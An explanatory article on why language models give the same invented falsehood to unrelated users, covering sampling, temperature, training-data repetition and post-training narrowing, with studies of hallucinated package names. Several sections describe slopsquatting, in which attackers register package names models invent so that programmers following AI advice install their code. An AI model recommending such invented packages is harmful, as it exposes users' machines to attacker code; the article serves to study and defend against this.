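# Correlated fabrications across independent users of the same language model

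## What it means for a fabrication to recur across users

A correlated fabrication is a falsehood that a language model invents and gives to two or more users who did not influence each other. For example, two programmers might separately ask a chatbot how to install the command-line tool of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and both be told to run "pip install huggingface-cli". Before December 2023 that command would have failed because PyPI, the public index that pip installs Python packages from, had no package called huggingface-cli.

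The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reports that Bar Lanyado, a security researcher at Lasso Security, saw models produce this name repeatedly and registered it as an experiment. The real tool is part of a package called huggingface_hub. If each programmer had received a different nonexistent name, two installations would have failed and little else would have happened. Because the name repeats, whoever registers it can put code on the machine of everyone who follows the same advice. For invented references, people and company policies, we can similarly ask how likely a model is to give the next user the same fabrication.

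### Sampling, temperature and sessions

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This random choice, called sampling, is the main reason the same question can get different answers.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose three candidate package names, each treated as a single token for simplicity, have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At 0 the software always picks the most likely name. Lowering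 the temperature therefore makes different sessions more likely to produce the same name, whether or not that name is real.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), a large study of invented package names, reports that most models run at a default temperature between 0.7 and 1. Some of the invented names recurred so persistently that the researchers believe a model would produce them even if it always chose its most likely token. Some newer models have dropped the temperature setting; Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores any value a programmer sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

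Two users of the same model share its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Answering a question doesn't change the weights. Anything particular to a conversation is in the text that the model receives with each request. Programmers who call a model through an API, an interface between programs, have usually had to resend the whole conversation every time. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a beta option that stores the conversation on the server instead, but the stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. A session is one conversation or request that shares no history with any other.

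Two sessions with the same prompt and settings are independent draws from one distribution. Fabrications given to strangers can be correlated in the sense that the same one recurs across sessions, even though no session affects another. Similarly, a loaded die lands on one face more often than the others, even though no roll affects the next.

Other users affect a session in one small way. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the variation at temperature 0 to this effect and stresses that no information leaks between requests. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that in Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 distinct texts. All of them matched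 for the first 102 tokens, so a false name within those tokens would have appeared in all 1,000 responses.

### What counts as a fabrication

The usual word for a model's false output is "hallucination", but researchers use it for many sorts of error. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) found 31 ways of framing the concept in 103 papers, only 44 of which defined it. The narrower term "fabrication" means a specific false output, such as a name, reference or policy, that the model presents as real but that matches nothing in the world.

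*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) makes much the same distinction between statements that conflict with known facts and information that a model invents and presents as true. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) further divides fabrication into entities that don't exist and unverifiable claims about real entities, such as a quotation that no reliable source can confirm or refute.

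Errors copied from a source fall outside the definition. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens a discussion of AI errors with this example. Many users could receive that falsehood, but it would come from the same web page, and correcting the page could correct the answer. Misreadings of a supplied document also fall outside the definition. If a model summarises a contract and gets the date wrong, the mistake concerns a text that perhaps only one user has, and Xu and colleagues class it as unfaithful to the input.

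They also exclude creative fiction, since a novelist who asks for a village name wants an invented one. The boundary depends on which world an answer is supposed to describe, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) illustrates with Sherlock Holmes. A user supplies a passage in which Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the actual world but contradicts the passage. Fabrications are judged against the actual world, provided the model presented its output as describing that world.

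Even then, the answer can depend on when and how one looks. A search of PyPI would have found huggingface-cli once Lanyado had registered it. For this reason, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), a test of five recent models, compared each package's creation date with the time a model produced its name. Churilov also had to remove 26 names from an earlier list of supposedly invented ones. The code containing them was correct, because Python programs sometimes load a package under a different name from the one used to install it.

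### Degrees of sameness and of recurrence

Two users can receive the same fabrication in three senses. In the strictest sense, they receive the same string, character for character. In a looser sense, they receive the same invented entity in different forms, as when two citations point to one nonexistent article but only one spells out the authors' first names. In the loosest sense, they receive the same false claim in different words, as when two customers are each wrongly told that a shop accepts returns for ninety days.

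Which sense of recurrence matters depends on the harm. A package installer looks up the exact name, so an attacker who has registered a fabricated name benefits only if the model repeats that spelling. Someone counting phantom references (citations to works that do not exist) would want to group variants of the same citation together. If two customers are told the same false returns policy, the wording hardly matters, because both may try to return goods after the real deadline.

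The choice of how to match answers also changes the figures considerably. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) drew three answers to each of several thousand factual questions from small language models and looked at the questions on which no answer was right. For one model, LLaDA 8B, on one set of trivia questions, a single wrong answer dominated in 77% of these cases when the researchers matched answers by shared words, but in only 44% when they required each answer to imply the other. The researchers also examined 181 questions more closely and found that LLaDA repeated a wrong answer verbatim on about 34% and in paraphrase on 63%, so counting only identical strings would have missed most of the repetition.

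Recurrence is the reappearance of a fabrication in another session, and it too comes in degrees, according to how much differs between the sessions:

- The same prompt, repeated. This resembles users who paste in the same error message or the same exam question.
- A reworded prompt. Two people want the same thing and ask for it in their own words.
- A different task. One person is building a web shop and another a weather app, and the same nonexistent package turns up in the code for both.
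- A different model. The users are customers of rival companies, so they do not even share weights.

Recurrence across unrelated users of one model most closely resembles recurrence across reworded prompts and different tasks. Churilov ran each of 39,969 programming prompts once on Claude Haiku 4.5, so any name that appeared in two responses came from two different prompts. False package names appeared in 2.34% of the responses, or roughly 935, but these contained only 605 distinct names, so some names must have recurred across prompts. Fabricated names also recur across models. All five models in that test produced 104 of the same nonexistent names, and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that many invented names for packages in the Rust programming language came from more than one model.

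When a fabricated name is copied widely, it can look as if a model has invented it many times. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, found a nonexistent package called react-codeshift in instructions for AI agents. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) reports that the name had reached 237 code repositories through copies of a single commit (one saved change to a project). If so, all 237 appearances come from one invention and don't show how often a model would produce the name independently.

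### Rate and concentration

How often a model fabricates is one quantity, and how far its fabrications gather on a few strings is another. The latter is their concentration. Two of the models that Darshan and colleagues tested show how far apart the two quantities can be. On the same 600 questions LLaDA 8B failed to give a right answer in any of its three attempts 381 times, and Dream 7B 372 times. By the usual measure they are about equally unreliable. But LLaDA had one dominant wrong answer on 275 of those questions, and Dream on only 93. Asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA gave *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. (*Bleak House* exists, so this is a wrong answer and not a fabrication. The comparison covers errors of every kind, from two small models, and three attempts are few.)

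The collision probability combines rate and concentration in one number. It is the chance that two independent sessions produce the same fabrication. If a model gives false output *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, two sessions both give it with probability *p*ᵢ², and adding up over all the false outputs gives

*C* = Σ *p*ᵢ²

Suppose model A gives the same false name in 30% of sessions and is otherwise right. Model B gives 300 different false names, each in 0.1% of sessions. Both are wrong 30% of the time.

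| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of fabrication | 30% | 30% |
| Collision probability | 0.3² = 0.09 | 300 × 0.001² = 0.0003 |
| Among 1,000 users | about 300 get the same false name | about one user per false name |
| Chance that another user gets the name you got | 30% | 0.1% |

If *r* is the fabrication rate and *q*ᵢ is the share of all fabrications that output *i* accounts for, then the chance that two sessions produce the same fabrication is *C* = *r*² × Σ *q*ᵢ². The sum is the chance that two sessions agree given that both fabricate, which is 1 for model A and 1/300 for model B. Halving the rate without changing the shares cuts *C* to a quarter. A developer could also reduce *C* a great deal by spreading the fabrications across more outputs, but the model would still fabricate just as often.

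Users can receive the same false name even when the collision probability is low. Among 1,000 users of model B there are 499,500 pairs, and about 150 of those pairs will share a false name. If model B has a million users, about 1,000 of them will receive each of its 300 false names. At that scale, even scattered fabrications reach many people, and concentration changes how large a share of users can receive the same one.

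### How well experiments stand in for users

In most experiments on recurrence, researchers send one prompt to a model many times through an API and count how often the same fabrication appears. The Register reported that Lanyado put 20 questions to each of four models 100 times. Spracklen and colleagues chose 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package name and repeated each one ten times, so their repetition figures don't describe prompts in general.

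Repeating a prompt also leaves out the variety in what people type. Suppose half of users choose a wording that produces a certain false name 30% of the time, and the other half choose a wording that never produces it. Testing each wording against itself gives collision probabilities of 0.09 and 0, which average 0.045. But two users picked at random both choose the first wording only a quarter of the time, so their chance of a match is 0.0225. In general, with the model and settings fixed, the average from same-prompt tests is at least as high as the chance of a match between two users whose prompts are drawn at random from the same pool.

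Small samples can miss fabrications that recur. Ten sessions contain 45 pairs, and for model B the chance of seeing any false name twice among them is little more than 1%, so an experimenter would conclude that its errors never repeat. Three samples are even less reliable. When Darshan and colleagues drew eighteen answers to a question instead of three, their finding on whether one wrong answer dominated stayed the same for only about 79% of the wrongly answered questions.

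Other kinds of evidence fill some of these gaps. Theory can identify the conditions under which a model should repeat a falsehood, but not how common those conditions are. Comparisons between models show whether a rival product would repeat the same falsehood. Audits of published papers find fabrications that people received and used, but an auditor who finds the same fake reference in five papers still has to work out whether all five authors got it from a model or four copied it from the fifth. A case report can establish that one fabrication reached many people, but not how often users received it, because nobody counted those who asked the same thing and got a true answer. Simulations of systemic risk trace the damage from shared errors under an assumption about how widely the errors are shared. Detection tests measure whether agreement between sessions distinguishes real outputs from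 invented ones.

None of these fully reproduces an ordinary user's situation. Spracklen and colleagues came closer than most by taking half of their prompts from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. But a chat product also adds its own hidden instructions, may carry over notes from the user's earlier conversations, and can often search the web before it answers. Churilov tested the models without agents that look things up, and notes that looking things up could eliminate invented names.

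## Theory of why separate sessions produce the same falsehood

Separate sessions are independent draws from one distribution, but their errors are correlated for anyone who doesn't know that distribution. Suppose a model gives one particular false answer in 90% of sessions on ten questions out of a hundred, and always answers the other ninety correctly. On a question picked at random, a user has a 9% chance of getting a false answer. If one user gets one, the question must be among the ten, so the chance that the next user to ask it gets the same falsehood rises from 9% to 90%. Both users get it 8.1% of the time, ten times the 0.81% we would get by multiplying 9% by 9%. Someone who already knew which ten questions were bad would learn nothing about the second user's answer from the first user's.

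Separate sessions produce the same falsehood because they use the same model weights. Training fixed the probability of each false answer before any user typed anything. A theory of correlated fabrication has to explain why false answers have any probability and why a single false answer sometimes has most of the probability.

### Why models give false answers

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model trained to predict text well will produce falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training data contain no errors. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule, so a model can only get them from its training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published.

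The proof uses an old estimate from the statistics of sampling. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds and 50 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how often a true statement will be one the model has never seen. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match real frequencies, like a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on days when it rains 30% of the time. It reserves about the right amount of probability for unseen facts. But nothing in the training data distinguishes those facts from a much larger number of similar statements that are false, so nearly all of the reserved probability lands on falsehoods. Hence

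rate of false output ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as plausible falsehoods outnumber facts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a more general bound by comparing writing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Any model can serve as a judge: accept a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. If this judge is wrong about a fraction *m* of a test set that is half valid strings and half errors, then

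rate of false output ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| is the number of valid strings and *δ* measures miscalibration. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model (one that has had no further training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and found that deliberately making a model overconfident about facts it had learned well could lower its rate of false output. References fit the theory less well than birthdays do. Most published works appear many times in the training data, in bibliographies, indexes and their authors' CVs, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent titles. They suggest other causes, such as a model's limited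 capacity.

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage developers from training models to answer "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.

This kind of grading also rewards giving the same guess every time. Suppose a model's training supports three answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. If the model always gives the most likely answer, its expected score is 0.4. If it samples according to the probabilities, its expected score is 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers, for instance by nine points on a test whose instructions are to answer only if more than 90% confident. That would discourage the 40% guess but not a false answer to which the model assigns a 95% probability,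 and false answers with such high probabilities are the most likely to recur.

### A bound on the rate of error, not on its concentration

Both bounds limit the total probability of falsehoods but not how it is divided among them. Suppose one model picks a random date whenever it has no record of a person's birthday, and another always picks 1 January. Each is wrong about 99.7% of the time, but two sessions give the same false date about 0.3% of the time with the first model and 99.7% with the second.

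Later theory has mostly addressed how often models produce falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes whether a calibrated model must produce falsehoods from how often it does, but neither question concerns which falsehoods it produces. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) come closer to addressing this in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, which points out that an algorithm with a low rate of false output can still have many false strings among its distinct outputs if it repeats the true ones more often.

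Calibration does limit concentration indirectly. The model that always picks 1 January is badly calibrated, since it gives probability 1 to answers that are nearly always wrong. If a model met the forecaster's standard, about nine in ten of the answers it gave in 90% of sessions would be true, though some users could still receive the same falsehood. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. We should therefore expect more of these repeated falsehoods in the models people actually use.

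Kalai and colleagues also give a small example of false answers that vary between attempts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. But three attempts can't rule out that the model gives one wrong date far more often than any other. A model that gave the same false date half the time, and a different one each other time, would still produce three different dates in about half of such tests.

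Other researchers have found that models can give false answers consistently and with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong despite having the knowledge to answer them. In one setup, about 20% of a Mistral model's false answers exceeded the threshold for high certainty. Some of the false answers also had low semantic entropy, which means that the model's repeated answers agreed in meaning. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of errors made despite having the knowledge were highly certain, depending on the model, prompt and certainty measure. Neither result explains why a model favours a particular false answer.

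### Falsehoods learned from the training data

The simplest explanation is that the model read the falsehood many times. Kalai and Vempala credit Lin and colleagues with the term "imitative falsehoods" for errors that a model picks up from its training data. Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and found that the largest models they tested were the least truthful. Those models are old, and post-training has since reduced errors of this kind. Published fabrications can enter training data in the same way as popular misconceptions, although a copied misconception is not itself a fabrication.

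Language models are disproportionately likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that several small models generated a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Larger models copied more, as did models sampled with less randomness. A model trained on data without the duplicates reproduced about a twentieth as much of its training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) also found that memorisation rises steadily with repetition, and *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) notes that duplicates can make a model's output less diverse.

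These experiments measured the copying of any text, true or false. If the same pattern holds for short claims, a model would repeat a falsehood found on ten pages far more than ten times as often as one found on a single page. Repetition also makes a model more likely to reproduce true statements, so the risk is greatest where the false version is common and the correction is rare.

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a good example. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s. The software used to digitise them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase later turned up in papers by Iranian scientists, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes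 the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist flagged it in November 2022.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which comes from a different company. The researchers think the most likely source is CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for training. Because the snippets led up to the phrase, the test shows that the newer models had memorised it but doesn't show whether they would produce it when a user asked about microscopes.

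### One most plausible wrong answer

Separate sessions can also give the same false answer when it appears nowhere in the model's training data, partly because some questions have few plausible wrong answers. If a model is wrong with probability *r* and spreads its errors evenly over |*E*| wrong answers, two independent sessions give the same wrong answer with probability *r*²/|*E*|. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, while two wrong guesses at a birthday match one time in 364 on average.

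Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, though the right answer is 1. When only two answers occur, two sessions agree at least half the time on average. The researchers suggest that such counting is hard for models because they receive the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. This difficulty and the model's weights are the same in every session.

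Naming conventions can narrow the range of names a model is likely to invent. Python programmers often install a tool under the name of the command that runs it, and the Hugging Face tool's command was huggingface-cli. Someone who knew the convention but not the package would probably guess that name too. A model could produce the false instruction by applying the convention to the real command, even if it had never seen the instruction on any page. Shared conventions could explain why all five of Churilov's models invented some of the same names, but so could shared training text.

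Longer fabrications should scatter more, because each part is another opportunity for two sessions to differ. Suppose a fabrication has *k* parts, and let *c*ⱼ be the chance that two sessions agree on part *j*, given that they have agreed on everything before it. The chance that the whole thing matches is

*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ

If every *c*ⱼ is one half, a package name with two parts matches a quarter of the time, and a reference with six parts (authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages) matches one time in 64. Some parts of a real reference are more predictable than others, since a well-known author and topic may make one journal an obvious choice. Still, the difference in the number of parts is a reason why invented package names repeat exactly while invented references mostly differ between sessions.

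Models also invent answers when no right one exists. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) asked several models for lists of works by people who do not exist, such as 25 manga by a made-up artist. The models never abstained. Invented entries made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones, which repeated themselves less within a list. The paper did not measure whether separate sessions invented the same titles. The models are also old, so the result is better evidence of the tendency to invent answers than of how often current models do it.

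### Narrowing by post-training

After a base model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers and then train it on human or automated judgements of which answers are better. This training can concentrate probability on fewer answers, whether they are true or false.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the effect to the people who compare answers, arguing that these raters prefer text that sounds typical even when it is no more correct. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, measuring the probability a base model assigned to each answer. Raters gave the more probable answers higher scores for helpfulness, and this held for both base models tested.

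The researchers model a rater's reward as an answer's true usefulness *u* plus *α* times the logarithm of its probability *p* under the base model. Training maximises reward but also charges a penalty, with weight *β*, for moving away from the base model. The best solution makes an answer's new probability proportional to *p* × exp(reward/*β*). If we insert the biased reward, this becomes

new probability ∝ *p*^*γ* × exp(*u*/*β*), where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

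Any positive *α* makes *γ* larger than 1. If several answers are equally useful, only the power *γ* changes their relative probabilities, and it works like a lower temperature. For example, several invented package names can seem equally useful to raters who can't tell that they are invented. If *α* equals *β*, *γ* is 2, which sharpens the probabilities exactly as halving the temperature would. Raters who check the names would instead push the model towards a real one. Post-training can therefore make fabrications rarer and also concentrate those that remain.

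*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) finds that the penalty itself biases models towards majority preferences. The two explanations are compatible, since biased ratings and an algorithm that favours the majority would reinforce each other.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, has some of the most relevant measurements because they concern factual questions. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped them by similarity. On 40% of the questions, all ten fell into one group. With a different grouping method, the figure was 79%. On a set of 200 questions, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave a single group of answers 1% of the time, and the post-trained version did so 28.5% of the time. The effect was much smaller in other models: 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 1% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for a model trained with the Tulu-3 recipe. Ten matching answers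 may all be correct, so these figures don't measure how often a model repeats a falsehood.

The stage of post-training where the narrowing happens seems to depend on the data. Liu found most of it in preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several versions of Olmo 3, a model whose weights and training data are public. One version lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning when it was fine-tuned on the written reasoning of two other models. Another, fine-tuned on more varied examples, lost 38% at that stage and a further 23% in preference training. Versions that skipped both stages kept 93%. Suppressing the model's written reasoning didn't restore the diversity, so the researchers conclude that the loss is in the weights.

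On average, 16 answers from the base Olmo model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct meanings, and 16 from the final models contained about 1.8. The variety of words stayed level or increased. With this kind of narrowing, users would get the same false claim in different words more often than in identical words. Some of the lost diversity is desirable because it comes from removing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone on one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the drop in diversity remained.

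Researchers dispute how general the narrowing is. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests and found that the average similarity within a model's responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt will inevitably be similar. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study still did so two to three times as often, so the criticism reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

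Schaeffer and colleagues also found strong concentration. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% compared it to a river, so two responses picked at random would both do so about 65% of the time. The rest included many rarer comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also be too diverse, depending on the model and the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) discusses typicality bias as a cause of collapse in stories. Requests for metaphors and stories have no right answer, but factual questions do, so responses to them may converge on the truth.

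### Temperature

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable answer even more probable. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer. If the true answer has a probability of 0.6 at a temperature of 1, the chance that two sessions both give the false one is 0.16 at that temperature, about 0.09 at 0.5 and zero at 0. If the false answer has a probability of 0.6 instead, the chances are 0.36, about 0.48 and 1. At a temperature of 0, users with the same prompt almost all get the true answer or almost all get the same false one.

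A higher temperature makes answers more varied but can also increase the error rate. Ivgi and colleagues found that raising it made Pythia-12B less repetitive, but the model gave fewer correct facts and more invented ones. A higher temperature also does not undo strong narrowing. An answer with a probability of 0.99 remains very likely when the software flattens the distribution slightly. In a test of 50 questions with five answers each, Liu found that all five answers fell into a single group on 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 38% at 1.5.

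### Shared causes outside the weights

Companies usually place a hidden system prompt before the user's message, with instructions about tone, products and policies. Many customers share the same prompt, so if it contains a mistake or an instruction never to admit ignorance, all of them are exposed to the resulting false answers. The same model might answer correctly in another company's product. A shared prompt can also reduce variety without containing any error, because it makes users' full inputs more alike. Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that even the fixed template around a chat message reduces the diversity of responses.

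Sessions are not independent when a service caches complete answers. To save money, a service may store an answer and serve it again to people who ask the same question, or one that its software classifies as similar, so one random draw reaches many users. (Many services store only the intermediate computations for a repeated prompt, which doesn't fix the answer.) Even if a model scatters its false answers over 300 names, everyone served the same cached answer gets the same name, so the collision probability among those users depends on the cache rather than the model.

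Search tools can give every user the same false page. The page then causes the shared error, so customers of rival companies can get the same error if their tools find that page. Search also prevents many fabrications by supplying the right answer, but Kalai and colleagues point out that grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Users might then get the same guess after the same failed search.

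### Published fabrications that return

Invented errors can become copied ones through a feedback loop. A model invents a reference or a package name, a user publishes it, and a search tool retrieves it or the next training run includes it. A search tool can return the error as soon as the page is indexed. Training has no effect until the next model is released, but that model can then repeat the error even after the page is gone.

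The loop could concentrate scattered fabrications on a single name. Suppose a model invents 300 names equally often and one happens to appear in a popular tutorial. Other sites copy the tutorial, so a later model's training data contains that name dozens of times and the other 299 hardly at all. If memorisation grows as steeply with repetition as Kandpal and colleagues found, the popular name's lead would widen with each round. Deduplication would slow this, though it might miss a name that appears in many different sentences.

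The case of "vegetative electron microscopy" fits only the later steps. A digitising error, not a language model, produced the phrase, but authors then published it, models learned it and it became more common in papers in the 2020s. Snoswell and colleagues found it in 22 papers and suspect that AI tools contributed to the rise. They note that a filter for the phrase would also remove articles that explain the mistake. In the react-codeshift case, a model did invent the name, but the case doesn't show that a later model learned it in training.

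Models can also learn directly from one another. Olmo 3's developers used answers from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and several GPT models as training examples. If a teacher model tends to give a false answer, models trained on its answers may learn to give it too, even if nobody has published it. Karouzos and colleagues also cite work showing that repeated training on generated text gradually removes rare outputs, which would further narrow the range of outputs.

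### Predictions

Each cause suggests what should happen to a recurring falsehood when an experimenter changes one condition at a time.

| Cause | Reworded question | Higher temperature | Different model | Another sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess at an arbitrary fact | Changes, as it does even with the same wording | Scatters further | Gives different falsehoods | No favourite in a large sample |
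| Falsehood in the training data | Usually survives | Mostly survives if the model saw it often | Survives if the training data overlap | The string predates the model |
| Naming convention | Survives if the task is the same | Gives way to other plausible names | Often survives | The name follows a pattern but has no earlier source |
| Post-training | The claim may survive in new words | Largely survives | Depends on the training recipe | The base model gives more varied answers |
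| Low temperature | May change if two answers are close | Weakens or disappears | May change | Sampling reveals close rivals |
| System prompt | Often survives | Depends on the instruction | May survive in the same product | Disappears when the prompt is removed |
| Cached answer | Survives only if the cache treats the questions as the same | No effect until the cache expires | Survives if the service keeps the cache | Whole responses match exactly |
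| Search result | Survives if the search finds the same page | Mostly survives | Survives if the tool finds the same page | Disappears when search is off |

Rewording is an ambiguous test, because some rewordings change the task. Zhang and colleagues found that a narrowed model's most likely answers depend on the kind of prompt. Asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee, a model gave the same one five times, but asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones. If a falsehood survives paraphrasing and disappears only when the prompt asks for several options, the model may still give it to most people who ask the ordinary question.

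Several causes can also act on the same answer. A convention may make a false name slightly more likely than other names, post-training may widen the gap, and a low sampling temperature may then make the name almost certain. Testing a second model can't distinguish a shared convention from shared training data, because either could lead both models to the same falsehood. With an open model such as Olmo 3, researchers could search the training data for the false name and compare the base model with each later version to see when that name became the most likely answer.

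## Experiments on invented software package names

Recurrence is easier to measure for package names than for most other fabrications. A lookup in a public registry shows within seconds whether a name exists. Names can be compared character by character, so nobody has to judge whether two differently worded answers make the same claim. Because package names are short and conventional, results for them may overstate how often longer fabrications, such as references, recur.

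It is hard to tell which packages a program needs, because code often refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. Spracklen and colleagues collected the install commands that models wrote unprompted, but these appeared in only about 7% of the output. They therefore also showed each program to the model that had written it and asked which packages it required. Separately, they gave the model the original task again and asked which packages would be useful. They counted any name missing from their January 2024 copy of PyPI or npm, the main registry for JavaScript, as invented. An invented name that someone had already registered by then counted as real, so the method could miss some fabrications.

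### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that language models invent, so that people who follow a model's advice install the registrant's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word and Andrew Nesbitt with popularising it. Typosquatting, an older trick, means registering a misspelling of a popular package's name, so it relies on programmers' typing errors rather than a model's mistakes.

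Installing a package can run its author's code on the programmer's machine, and Churilov notes that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. Registration is free, but each registration covers only one exact name, so an attacker gains the most from registering the names that recur most often.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues first posted their study in 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models on Python tasks and 14 of them on JavaScript tasks, producing 576,000 code samples. Half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow, and a Llama model created the other half by turning descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks.

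The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of these mentions (19.7%) referred to packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate for Python, at 3.59%, and CodeLlama 7B the highest, at 26.12%.

The invented mentions contained 205,474 distinct names, so the average name appeared only about twice. These figures don't show whether a second programmer who sent the same prompt to the same model would get the same invented names, because each model wrote code for each task only once. A name could appear again in the answers to the two follow-up questions about packages, or because another task or another model led to it.

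### Repeating prompts that had already failed

Spracklen and colleagues picked 500 prompts at random from those that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. They tested only Python, with four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. Of the original invented names, 43% reappeared in all ten new responses and 39% in none. In total, 58% reappeared more than once.

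We can get the remaining shares by subtraction. The last column of the table shows the expected result if every name had an even chance of appearing in each response.

| New responses containing the name | Share of names | Expected share at an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 2 to 9 | 15% | 98.8% |
| All 10 | 43% | 0.1% |

For all four models, the distribution has two peaks with little between them. A name that a model produces 90% of the time would appear in all ten responses only about 35% of the time, so most names in the upper peak must have had probabilities close to 1. Most names in the lower peak must have had low probabilities, since even a name with a 5% chance would be absent from all ten responses only 60% of the time. Some prompts apparently lead a model to produce the same name almost every time, while others lead it to produce any of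 many names with similar probabilities.

On average, a new response contained the original name between 46% and 57% of the time, depending on how the middle group was distributed. This estimates the chance that, after one user gets a false name, a second user who sends the same prompt gets it too. Choosing prompts that had already produced a false name suits this estimate but would overstate the risk from an arbitrary prompt.

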